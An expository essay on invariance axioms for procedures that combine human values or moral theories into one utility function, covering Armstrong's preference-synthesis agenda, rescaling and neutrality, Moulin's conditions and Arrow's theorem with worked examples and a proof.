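# Invariance axioms for procedures that combine human values into one utility function

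## What does it mean to test a value-synthesis procedure for invariance?

People disagree about what is good, and a single person often wants conflicting things. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have proposed ways to combine such values into one utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. Such a *procedure* takes several utility functions or rankings as *inputs* and returns a single one. The complete list of inputs is a *profile*. An invariance axiom requires the result to stay the same when the profile changes in a particular way that ought not to matter, such as swapping two people's names or measuring one person's utility in a different unit. Most of these axioms look harmless individually, but simple procedures violate some of them, and some cannot all be satisfied together. Arrow's impossibility theorem about rankings is the best-known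 example of such a conflict.

### Armstrong's agenda and its relatives

In June 2019, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda that proposes one such procedure in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which an AI infers what people want. The AI does most of the inferring, and its designers supply the assumptions and the synthesis process.

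The inputs are what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a mental model of some situation, between states that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor with everything else the same. Each has a weight for its strength. A person has at most a few of these in mind at any moment, so the agenda uses short hypothetical questions to bring out the rest, worded to avoid pushing the person toward an answer. An algorithm then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group into a full preference, which compares all possible worlds in that one respect. It rescales the full preferences and takes their weighted sum. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

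Armstrong aims to construct a utility function from human values, without assuming that people already have one. He wants this form because such preferences tend to stay stable when an agent modifies itself and transfer easily between agents or situations. The construction involves many choices. Armstrong hopes that these choices don't matter much and that every reasonable version avoids disaster, and invariance tests are a way to check part of this.

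Armstrong has already changed the combination step once for this kind of reason. The original plan was to turn each partial preference into a normalized utility function and add these together, but he dropped it in *Toy model piece #5*. Suppose a person prefers world y to world x and world z to y, each with weight 1. Addition puts z one unit above x. A third partial preference, for z over x with weight 1, adds nothing to the ranking because it follows from the other two, but including it puts z two units above x. Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a target distance between two worlds and picks the utility function that comes closest to the targets. If closeness is measured by squared error, z starts two units above x, and the third preference reduces the distance to 4/3. That seems the right direction, since the third preference rates z only one unit better than x.

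In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, an early critic thought that the agenda had too many hand-designed parts and suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in eliciting the partial preferences. Invariance tests don't help with that step, because they apply only after the partial preferences have been elicited.

The same arithmetic applies whether the inputs are one person's wishes, the utility functions of several people, or the verdicts of several moral theories between which someone is undecided. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call the problems of comparing people and comparing theories "formally analogous". They suggest more tentatively that their methods might also work for goods that are hard to compare, such as human wellbeing and the state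 of the environment.

When moral theories are weighted by credence, an unlikely theory can decide a choice just because it uses larger numbers. Suppose someone has 99% credence in average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, and 1% in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. They must choose between creating one person with wellbeing 10 and creating a thousand people with wellbeing 1 each. Weighted by credence, the single person scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, and the thousand score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10.99, so the total utilitarian choice wins. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong uses a similar example and adds a third theory that multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. If one option has a population of ten thousand, this theory decides the choice at practically any credence above zero.

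The three readings do differ. Credences supply the weights for moral theories, whereas people usually get equal weights. People can also bargain and threaten. Armstrong starts from a single uncertain agent in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* to rule out extortion, since the agent's only opponent is itself. Many people also have preferences about how *other* people live, which Armstrong lists in *Combining individual preference utility functions* as one reason to hesitate before simply adding up the utility functions of a whole population. These differences affect which tests are worth requiring, but not how to state a test or compute whether a procedure passes it.

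### What the numbers in an input mean

A utility function such as (10, 1, 0) over three options contains more than a ranking. The extra content comes from choices between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, meaning the higher average utility weighted by probability. The entry *VNM Theorem* on the website LessWrong lists the conditions, which in plain words are these:

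- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

A utility function that matches preferences in this way *represents* them, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. These conditions are standards for a rational agent, and real people break them fairly often. The procedures discussed here mostly assume that each input meets them.

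If a person's utilities for options A, B and C are (10, 1, 0), then B for certain is as good to them as a gamble with a 1/10 chance of A and a 9/10 chance of C, because both have expected utility 1. That indifference is a fact about the person, but the number 10 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale and zero point. A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by a positive constant *a* and adds a constant *b*. Every expected utility E then becomes *a*E + *b*, so all comparisons between lotteries stay the same. Such transformations can turn (10, 1, 0) into (20, 2, 0) or (110, 101, 100), and all three lists describe the same preferences. They also preserve the ratios between utility differences, so B is always one tenth of the way up from C to A.

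This freedom is harmless for one person but becomes a problem when utilities are compared or added across people. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Adding a constant to Alice's utilities raises every option's total equally, so the ranking of the options stays the same. But multiplying her utilities by a positive constant can change which option has the highest total.

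### A running example

Suppose a procedure combines two inputs, U and V, by adding their raw utilities with equal weight. U assigns utilities (10, 1, 0) to options A, B and C, and V assigns (0, 10, 3). The inputs might be one person's ambition and attachment to family, where A is a grand job abroad, B is a dull job around the corner from the person's parents, and C is a bad job a few hours away from them. They could also be two people or two moral theories.

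| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 3 |

B wins. If U is instead written as (20, 2, 0), which represents the same preferences, the totals become 20, 12 and 3, and A wins.

In this example, the unit in which U is written settles every comparison on which U and V disagree, even though the unit carries no information about anybody's values. The usual minimum requirement for a procedure is the *Pareto* condition, under which the result must rank one option above another whenever every input does. U and V both rank B above C, so the result must too. They disagree about every other pair, so Pareto allows A to come first, second or last. Multiplying U by a positive number *k* makes the totals 10*k* for A, *k* + 10 for B and 3 for C. B stays above C for every such *k*. A comes last when *k* is below 0.3, second when it is between 0.3 and 10/9,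 and first when it is higher. Changing the unit can therefore produce every strict ranking that Pareto allows.

### The formal definition

Write *x* for a profile and F for a procedure, so that F(*x*) is the result. Let *g* be a change to the profile and *h* the change to the result that one is prepared to accept. F passes the test if

F(*g*(*x*)) = *h*(F(*x*)) for every profile *x*.

Changing the profile and then applying the procedure must give the same result as applying the procedure and then making the permitted change. Utility functions count as the same if they represent the same preferences, as U + V and 2U + 2V do. In the example, *g* doubles the first row and *h* does nothing, so the left side is (20, 12, 3) and the right side is (10, 11, 3). Raw addition fails the test because the left side ranks A highest and the right side ranks B highest.

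Many tests require the result to stay the same when the inputs change in a certain way, but renaming the options is different. If A and B trade labels throughout the profile, they should trade labels in the result too. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, call a rule R *invariant* under a change *g* when R(*g*(E)) = R(E) for every election E, and *equivariant* when R(*g*(E)) = *g*(R(E)). Anonymity (it does not matter who holds which input) is an invariance, while neutrality (the options' names do not matter) and reversal symmetry (reversing every input reverses the result) are equivariances. The distinction matters because, as Hadjibeyli and Wilson point out, a voting rule whose output stays fixed when the candidates trade names must either choose the same thing at every election or always declare a tie among everything.

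The tester must fix *h* in advance, from *g* alone. If *h* could depend on the profile, the tester could always choose it to match whatever change the procedure happened to make, and every procedure would pass. The definition also requires the condition to hold for every profile. In the example, multiplying U by 1.05 gives totals of 10.5, 11.05 and 3, which leaves the ranking intact. But multiplying U by 2 changes the ranking, and that single failure shows that raw addition depends on units, even if a hundred other tests succeed.

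Mathematicians often describe such changes as a group acting on a set, where a group is roughly a collection of changes that one can combine and undo. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) defines anonymity and neutrality in this way for general kinds of preferences and decisions, letting the same relabelings act on both. Permuting names and rescaling utilities fit this description well, but copying does not, because a profile without copies cannot be produced by copying. Under Dodgson's rule, a nineteenth-century voting method, replacing every voter with the same number of identical voters can change the winner. Hadjibeyli and Wilson trace this known defect to the fact that the changes involved do not form a group. When a change adds or removes options, *h* needs some care because the old and new results cover different lists. The natural requirement is that the options common to both keep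 their ranking.

### What the tests change

The table above represents the profile, with an input in each row and an option in each column. We can group the tests by the part of the table they change.

| What changes | In the running example | What the result may do |
|---|---|---|
| Names | U and V trade places, or A and B trade labels | Nothing for inputs; the same relabeling for options |
| Units | (10, 1, 0) becomes (20, 2, 0) | Nothing |
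| Columns | C drops out, or a copy of A joins the list | The remaining or original options keep their ranking; the copy ties with A |
| Rows | A second copy of V appears | Depends on what the copy stands for |
| Description of the world | The agent will first see the color of a distant star | Options that ignore the color keep their ranking |

The entry for rows is vague because the right result depends on what the new row represents, which the table alone doesn't show. If the row is a second person who agrees with V, most people would want B's position to improve. If it is the same person's value recorded under a second name, adding it should change nothing.

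Adding a seemingly trivial detail to the description of the world can greatly enlarge the table. The star's color is Armstrong's example of information that affects no utility function. But once the agent can respond to the color, "A if the star is redder than expected, B if it is bluer" is a policy like any other, and three options become nine. If both colors are equally likely, this policy scores 5.5 under U and 5 under V. It is not a copy of A or B, even though nobody would say that the agent's situation has changed in any way that matters.

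Units raise a different difficulty. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) compares two versions of one utility function to the kilogram and gram scales. It describes the standard requirement, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, that profiles differing only in representation must lead to the same ranking. Which profiles differ only in representation depends on what one thinks people can meaningfully compare. At one extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, any two profiles with the same individual rankings count as equivalent. At the other, two profiles count as equivalent only if multiplying every utility in one by the same positive number gives the other. Adding raw utilities satisfies this weaker requirement.

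But a doubled row of numbers might also mean that someone cares twice as much. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that the usual framework cannot distinguish such a change from a change of scale, and Nebel agrees. This matters for Armstrong's agenda, where weights are supposed to record real strength of preference. If U's numbers already included such a weight, on a scale shared with V, then doubling them would mean that the person's preferences were twice as strong, and the switch from B to A might be correct. The units test applies only when the doubling is just a change of units. Whoever applies the test has to specify whether it is, because this can't be determined from the numbers alone.

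### Tests and substantive demands

Pareto constrains the result at each single profile, so it is not an invariance test, which compares the results at two profiles without assessing whether either is good. Some procedures that nobody would want show the difference. A procedure that declares all options equally good, whatever the inputs, passes every test in the table but fails Pareto. One that always returns the first input respects Pareto and passes the units test, failing only when the inputs are swapped. Adding the raw inputs respects Pareto and gives the same result when they are swapped, but fails the units test. Passing invariance tests is therefore not enough to recommend a procedure without some requirement that its result reflect the inputs.

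Lists of axioms in this field usually mix the two kinds with a third, which concerns the form of the procedure. The list in Armstrong's *simple theory* post is typical. Its invariance tests include symmetry between strategies, indifference to cloned strategies, the irrelevance of certain observations, and a reflection axiom about replacing a utility function by its negative. Two other axioms concern form. One requires the result to vary continuously with the agent's uncertainty, and the other requires the procedure to rescale each utility function separately before adding them.

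People disagree about which changes should not matter. Under Armstrong's symmetry axiom, no reshuffling of the agent's strategies should matter. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objected that real strategies have internal structure, because they are built from separate responses to separate observations, and that an arbitrary reshuffling scrambles it. On that view, a procedure that fails the symmetry test may be responding to a real difference between strategies. Symmetry also conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of the available options to depend only on preferences among those options. Armstrong kept symmetry and gave up independence, while the commenter would rather give up symmetry.

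## Should names or units of measurement affect the result?

Most lists of axioms include some version of three requirements about names and units. For inputs *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ they are:

- Anonymity: F(*u*₂, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) = F(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ), and likewise for any other reordering of the inputs.
- Neutrality: F(*u*₁∘σ, …, *u*ₙ∘σ) = F(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)∘σ for every permutation σ of the options, where *u*∘σ gives each option *x* the utility that *u* gives to σ(*x*).
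- Rescaling invariance: F(*a*₁*u*₁ + *b*₁, …, *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*ₙ) = F(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) for all positive *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and any *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ.

The argument for anonymity and neutrality is impartiality. Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that if two people exchanged all their preferences, a planner should evaluate every option as before. They consider neutrality the most important impartiality requirement apart from anonymity. Many procedures satisfy both because their definitions never single out a particular input or option. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) gives the Borda rule and relative utilitarianism as examples. The Borda rule ranks options by how often they are preferred to other options, added up over all inputs. Relative utilitarianism rescales each input so that its worst option gets 0 and its best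 gets 1, then adds the rescaled inputs. A hierarchical dictatorship, where one person decides and the next in line only breaks ties, is neutral but not anonymous.

When the inputs have weights, anonymity should mean that renaming the theories doesn't change the result, as long as each theory keeps its weight. Someone with 99% credence in one moral theory and 1% in another would not want the same result if the two credences were swapped. This form of anonymity holds automatically under Armstrong's axioms, because the procedure takes a probability distribution over utility functions, without separate names for them.

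The argument for rescaling invariance is that the units carry no information, as with Alice's coffee and Bob's beer. Moulin makes the same point in *Voting and Social Choice* about two voters who want different candidates to win. Rescaling invariance limits the information a planner may use. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) compare five sets of axioms that differ mainly in what information they allow. If the planner may compare units, more procedures are available.

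A procedure can satisfy the requirement by rescaling each input in a standard way before adding. But there are many standard ways. Armstrong considers five in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, and all of them satisfy his symmetry axiom, which is his version of neutrality. Here are two of the five, applied to the running example with U = (10, 1, 0) and V = (0, 10, 3):

| Each input rescaled so that | A | B | C |
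|---|---|---|---|
| its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| its worst option gets 0 and its average is 1 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 0.69 |

Doubling U changes neither row, but B wins in the first and A wins in the second. These requirements therefore rule out raw addition but don't determine what should replace it.

### The conflict with naming a single winner

Anonymity and neutrality conflict if a procedure must always pick exactly one winner. Suppose there are two options, and one input ranks A above B while a second ranks B above A. Say the procedure picks A. If the options trade labels, the first input ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, so neutrality requires B to win. But these are the original rankings in the opposite order, so anonymity requires A to win. Picking B at the start leads to the same contradiction. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* gives this proof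 and describes the result as folklore.

When there are only two options, rescaling invariance means that a stronger preference in U than in V cannot settle a disagreement between them. Every utility function that is not indifferent between the options can be rescaled to (1, 0) or (0, 1), so any disagreement becomes symmetric. With three or more options, exact symmetry between utilities is a coincidence, though it is still common between rankings.

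Whether the conflict arises depends on the numbers of voters and options. When *n* voters rank *m* options without ties, an anonymous and neutral rule that respects Pareto and always names a single winner exists if and only if no number from 2 to *m* divides *n*. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1980, and Ozkes and Sanver (2020) state and extend the result in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*. Such a rule therefore exists for five voters with up to four options and for seven voters with up to six, but never for an even number of voters.

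To see why the condition is necessary, suppose *d* divides *n* and lies between 2 and *m*. Split the voters into *d* equal groups and pick *d* options. The first group ranks them 1, 2, 3, …, *d*, the second ranks them 2, 3, …, *d*, 1, and so on through the cycle. Every voter ranks all other options below these *d*, so Pareto excludes them. Replacing each of the *d* options with the next one in the cycle gives the same profile with the groups in a different order, so none of the *d* can win alone.

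Ozkes and Sanver show that a simple rule works when the condition holds. The rule keeps the options with the most first places, deletes the rest from everyone's ranking, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining options then all have the same number of first places, so the number of remaining options must divide *n*. Since no number from 2 to *m* does, only one option is left.

Dropping Pareto helps, but the rule may then have to choose an option that every voter likes least. Without Pareto, Moulin's 1991 condition is that *m*, the number of options, must not be a sum of divisors of *n*, the number of voters, that are greater than 1. Two voters and three options meet this condition, since 3 is not a sum of 2s. But suppose one voter ranks x first, y second and z last, and the other ranks y first, x second and z last. Swapping x and y in both rankings has the same effect as swapping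 the voters, so neither x nor y can win alone, and the rule has to choose z.

The condition always fails when there are at least as many options as voters, because the number of voters, *n*, divides itself. This is the normal case when the voters are one person's handful of values and the options are an agent's enormous number of policies. A procedure that returns a strict ranking of all options must meet the same condition as a single-winner rule that satisfies Pareto, even if the procedure is not required to satisfy Pareto.

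### Ties, lotteries and tie-breakers

The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to allow ties. A procedure that returns a utility function can give A and B the same number, but the agent that uses the function still has to choose an action.

The procedure could flip a coin between A and B. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), a rule that returns lotteries is neutral if renaming an option does not change its probability. Giving A and B equal chances satisfies both neutrality and anonymity. But the combined utility function cannot rank the coin flip above both A and B, because the flip's expected utility is halfway between theirs. If A and B have equal utility, the flip is as good as either. The randomization therefore has to be an extra rule for choosing among the best options.

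A tie-breaker gives a definite winner but treats options or voters unequally. Breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the options violates neutrality, and letting one voter break them violates anonymity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) considers the same choice for majority rule with an even number of voters, where a casting vote or the status quo can break the tie.

Feys (2026) proves in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* that a strict tie-break always needs outside information when the situation is symmetric. His example is the 2010 Wimbledon match that ended 70–68 in the final set. Wimbledon later capped that set at 12–12. Nothing in the record favors either player at that score, so a short, separate playoff decides the match.

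*Most Equitable Voting Rules* shows that, for many kinds of ballots, there is a tie-breaker that violates anonymity or neutrality only at profiles where every tie-breaker would. Ozkes and Sanver weaken neutrality, requiring only that each option win at the same number of profiles. Suppose two voters choose among three options. If their favorites differ, one can break the tie as in rock-paper-scissors, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Each option then wins at 12 of the 36 possible profiles, and the rule satisfies both anonymity and Pareto.

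### Consumer surplus depends on the unit of account

Total consumer surplus, a standard measure in economics, fails neutrality. It expresses each person's utility as an amount of one good, usually money, and adds up the amounts. Peitler and Schlag show that choosing a different good as the unit of account can reverse the ranking.

The two goods are rice and wine. Person 1 gets utility 1 from a unit of rice and 3 from a unit of wine. Person 2 gets utility 2 from a unit of rice and 1 from a unit of wine. Option *a* gives person 1 one unit of wine, and option *b* gives person 2 two units of rice. Nobody gets anything else.

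| | Surplus counted in rice | Surplus counted in wine |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: one wine for person 1 | 3 | 1 |
| *b*: two rice for person 2 | 2 | 4 |

Option *a* wins if we count in rice, but switching to wine makes *b* win. (The paper prints 2 instead of 4, apparently counting only one of person 2's two units, but the ranking reverses either way.) Formally, the renaming swaps the amounts of rice and wine in every option. Neutrality requires the ranking to follow the new names, but the measure still counts in whichever good is listed first.

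Consumer surplus does pass the other two tests. It treats people alike, and doubling all of one person's utilities has no effect because converting them into rice cancels the factor. It also has a justification when people can pay compensation in the unit of account, because a higher total then means that the winners could compensate the losers. Peitler and Schlag's complaint concerns cases where nobody pays compensation.

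Peitler and Schlag give an example in which a monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35. If price discrimination were banned, everyone would pay $30. Students' surplus would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 and adults' would rise from $61,250 to $80,000, so the two groups' total surplus would rise. Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would get at a price of zero, an approach they derive from other axioms. The students' share falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are equally many students and adults, the average share falls, so the ban looks harmful by this measure.

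A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly proposed rescaling moral theories so that a dollar has the same value under each. Armstrong replied that this reflects only local properties of a theory, so very similar theories can get very different weights. The commenter then noticed a worse problem with theories whose utility is logarithmic in money. Spending less on such a theory makes an extra dollar more valuable under it, so the rescaling reduces its weight. It then gets even less money, and in the limit it gets none. The commenter still considered the method reasonable for learning values, but not for moral uncertainty.

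### Which permutations are true symmetries?

Neutrality seems obvious for candidates in an election, but policies can have structure that an arbitrary reshuffling scrambles. The commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* made this point, and the star example illustrates it.

Without C, there are four policies, which can be written AA, AB, BA and BB, where AB means "A if red, B if blue". If both colors are equally likely, the expected utility under U is 10 for AA, 5.5 each for AB and BA, and 1 for BB. The expected utility of any policy is the sum of one term for what the agent does after red and another for what it does after blue. So even if the agent cares about the color, the expected utilities of AA and BB must always add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, which is 11 here.

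If AB and BB are swapped, AA and BB together score 15.5, while AB and BA together score 6.5. No utility function over colors and actions has these expected values. Only 8 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four policies keep these two sums equal. The commenter argued that the other rearrangements are not true symmetries, and that there is no reason for a procedure to respect them.

Armstrong first replied that he had picked a simple example of symmetry, and asked what structure the commenter had in mind. In his follow-up on outcomes and strategies, also titled *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he in effect accepts the objection by counting only *stable* permutations. These turn every utility function that could arise from the agent's possible histories into another such function. In the star example, they are the 8 just mentioned. Stable permutations always exist if the agent has a real choice,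 because swapping two actions at a final decision produces one.

But the restriction weakens the axiom. If the agent can also quit before seeing the star, every stable permutation maps quitting to itself, because no other policy has the same place in the structure. Armstrong proves that such fixed policies can occur, and symmetry alone does not determine how they compare with the rest.

### From symmetry to a common scale

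Symmetry can also help determine how to combine utility functions. If two utility functions have equal credence and are mirror images of each other, nothing distinguishes them, so adding them with equal weight seems right. But this argument doesn't apply when the credences are 49% and 51%. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) extends the idea to unequal credences and to any two functions that contain the same numbers in a different order.

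For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in *u* = (3, 1, 0) and 0.6 in *v* = (0, 3, 1), where the entries are the utilities of options A, B and C. Armstrong reinterprets this as ordinary uncertainty about consequences, in which the agent has a single utility function that gives 3, 1 and 0 to three outcomes but is unsure which option leads to which outcome. With probability 0.4, A, B and C lead to the outcomes worth 3, 1 and 0, and with probability 0.6 they lead to those worth 0, 3 and 1. The expected utilities are 1.2, 2.2 and 0.6, so the agent should choose B, just as if it had added 0.4*u* and 0.6*v*.

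Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that Armstrong's argument relied on a hidden assumption. He guessed that the assumption lay in how Armstrong matched options with outcomes, and that a different matching would generally lead to a different recommendation. Armstrong answered that every matching gives the same recommendation. That seems right, since relabeling the outcomes doesn't change any expected utility.

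But I think the suspicion points to a real assumption elsewhere.

The reinterpretation treats the best outcome under *u* as equal in value to the best outcome under *v*. Suppose *u* concerns which sandwich to eat and *v* concerns whose life to save. Their rescaled numbers could still match, and the argument would then give both the same scale. Neutrality and rescaling invariance together support this, because they allow only the pattern of numbers to affect the result. Someone who thinks more is at stake in *v* will reject it. Armstrong calls the argument suggestive and does not claim that it proves any particular way of rescaling correct.

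### The clash with irrelevant alternatives

Armstrong uses symmetry for a negative result as well, in *No independence of irrelevant alternatives picture proof*. He takes independence of irrelevant alternatives to mean that deleting losing options leaves the winner in place. Two inputs give five options these utilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
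| Second input | 3 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Swapping the inputs and reversing the order of the options gives the same table. A symmetric procedure that picks one option must therefore pick option 3. Options 2 and 4 also cannot tie for best if the result is a utility function that respects Pareto for lotteries, because an even gamble between them gives each input an expected 1.9, which is worse for both than option 3.

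Suppose we now delete options 4 and 5, which lost. We then halve the first input's utilities and subtract 2 from the second's, which changes neither input's preferences. The remaining options have utilities (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). This profile is symmetric around option 2, so option 2 must win. But deleting losing options was supposed to leave option 3 as the winner.

Several commenters objected that the rescaling breaks the original symmetry, and that the axis of symmetry should move with the points. Armstrong replied that the symmetry belongs to the set of options, and that the scales are only a way of drawing that set. He is right if we accept rescaling invariance, but someone who believes that the original units were comparable can reject it and so avoid the contradiction.

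Another commenter argued that options 4 and 5 were not irrelevant, because they are bargaining chips for the first input, and removing them shifts power to the second. Armstrong agreed that any symmetric bargaining solution will have bargaining chips. This explanation fits two people negotiating better than it fits one person's conflicting values, which don't negotiate. A weaker form of independence still holds, in which deleting options in mirror-image pairs, such as 2 and 4, leaves option 3 the winner.

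## Can a procedure ignore irrelevant alternatives?

Majority rule seems to ignore irrelevant alternatives perfectly. To compare x with y, it counts how many voters prefer each, and nothing else matters. But suppose three voters have these rankings, best option first:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | z |
| y | z | x |
| z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. So x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this Condorcet's paradox. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent that outcome, because x would need a higher number than y, y than z, and z than x. The three voters could also be three values of one person choosing among three jobs.

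### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority rule. Take any finite number of voters and at least three options. Each voter has a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow's conditions on a rule are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Transitivity: the result is itself a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
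- Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): how the result ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

The theorem is that any rule meeting all four conditions is a dictatorship. The result always follows one particular voter's strict preferences, whatever the other voters prefer. If the inputs are one person's values, a single value is the dictator, and the other values can at most break ties between options it ranks equally.

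### A proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) identifies the voter who must be the dictator. The simplest of the three proofs goes as follows.

If every voter ranks an option b either strictly first or strictly last, the result must also rank b strictly first or strictly last, even if the voters are evenly split. Otherwise, there would be two other options, a and c, such that the result ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c. Suppose every voter now moves c above a. Since b is at one end of every ranking, they can do this without changing how they compare b with anything. By IIA, the result still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it ranks a at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so by Pareto the result must rank c strictly above a, which is a contradiction.

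Next, we start with a profile in which every voter ranks b last, so the result ranks b last too, by Pareto. The voters then move b from last place to first, one at a time. After the final move, the result ranks b first by Pareto, so b must leave last place at some voter's move. We call this voter the pivot. Every voter ranks b either first or last throughout, so b can't land in the middle of the result and must jump straight from last place to first.

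The pivot decides every comparison between options other than b. Take two such options, a and c, and suppose the pivot prefers a to c. Let the pivot place b between them. Voters who moved before the pivot rank b first, those who haven't moved yet rank b last, and all of them may rank a and c in any order. Every voter compares a with b as they did just before the pivot's move, when b was last in the result, so a beats b. Every voter compares b with c as they did just after the pivot's move, when b was first in the result, so b beats c. By transitivity, a beats c. By IIA, this doesn't depend on where anyone put b, so the result ranks a above c whenever the pivot does.

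That leaves comparisons between b and some other option a. Repeating the argument with a third option c in the role of b yields a voter who decides every comparison that doesn't involve c, including a against b. But the original pivot's move alone changed how the result ranks a and b, so this voter must be the pivot.

The proof needs an unrestricted domain because it repeatedly rearranges people's rankings. Pareto determines where alternative b starts and ends in the social ranking, transitivity links the comparisons through b, and IIA lets conclusions about one profile apply to another.

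### Rules that survive when one condition goes

The Borda rule violates only IIA. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with *m* options a first place earns *m* − 1 points and a last place earns none. If one voter ranks b first, a second and c last, while another ranks a first, c second and b last, a gets 3 points, b gets 2 and c gets 1. So b lands in the middle although both voters put it at an extreme. If both voters now swap a and c, the order becomes c, b, a. Neither voter has changed any comparison with b, but b now beats a and loses to c, so the proof's opening step fails for this rule.

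Each of the other conditions also has a rule that satisfies everything else:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule with an odd number of voters, if the options lie on a line and every voter likes options less the farther they are from a favorite, in either direction |
| Transitivity | Majority rule |
| Pareto | All options tie, whatever the voters think |
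| IIA | The Borda rule |
| No dictator | Copy voter 1's ranking |

A procedure that returns a utility function can't drop transitivity, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Few people would give up Pareto or accept a dictator. Restricting the domain works for some political questions, but one person's conflicting values may not fit along a single dimension. IIA is therefore the condition people usually consider dropping.

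### Utilities on separate scales

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters supply utilities instead of rankings, if each voter's utilities may be rescaled separately. Utilities can include the information about strength of preference that rankings omit, but supplying them is not enough by itself to avoid the impossibility.

For utilities, IIA means that the combined ranking of A and B depends only on the numbers that the inputs give to A and B. Suppose a person's utility function gives them 10 and 1 in one profile, and 3 and 2 in another. Multiplying the second function by 9 and subtracting 17 turns 3 and 2 into 10 and 1. The same can be done for any two utility functions that order A and B the same way, since two points are enough to fix a scale. So if every input orders A and B the same way in two profiles, we can rescale one profile until all its numbers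 for A and B match those in the other. By rescaling invariance, this doesn't change the result, and by IIA, two profiles with the same numbers for A and B must rank them the same way. The combined ranking of A and B therefore depends only on how each input orders them, not on strength of preference, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Using choices between lotteries doesn't avoid the impossibility either. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that the impossibility holds for inputs that meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Kalai and Schmeidler proved it ten years later for four or more options, and Hylland then removed a continuity assumption from their proof.

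Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of what IIA forces a procedure to ignore. One person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another person's are 0, 1 and α. IIA requires the same ranking for every α strictly between 0 and 1. But it seems reasonable to rank the third option last if α is 0.01, since it is then nearly as bad as each person's worst option, and first if α is 0.99, since it is then nearly as good as each person's best.

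Relative utilitarianism does respond to α, so it violates IIA. In the running example, where U = (10, 1, 0) and V = (0, 10, 3), it gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 1.1, so B wins. Now suppose V's value for C falls from 3 to −10. Rescaled, V becomes (0.5, 1, 0), and the totals are 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so the winner changes to A.

### What comparability restores

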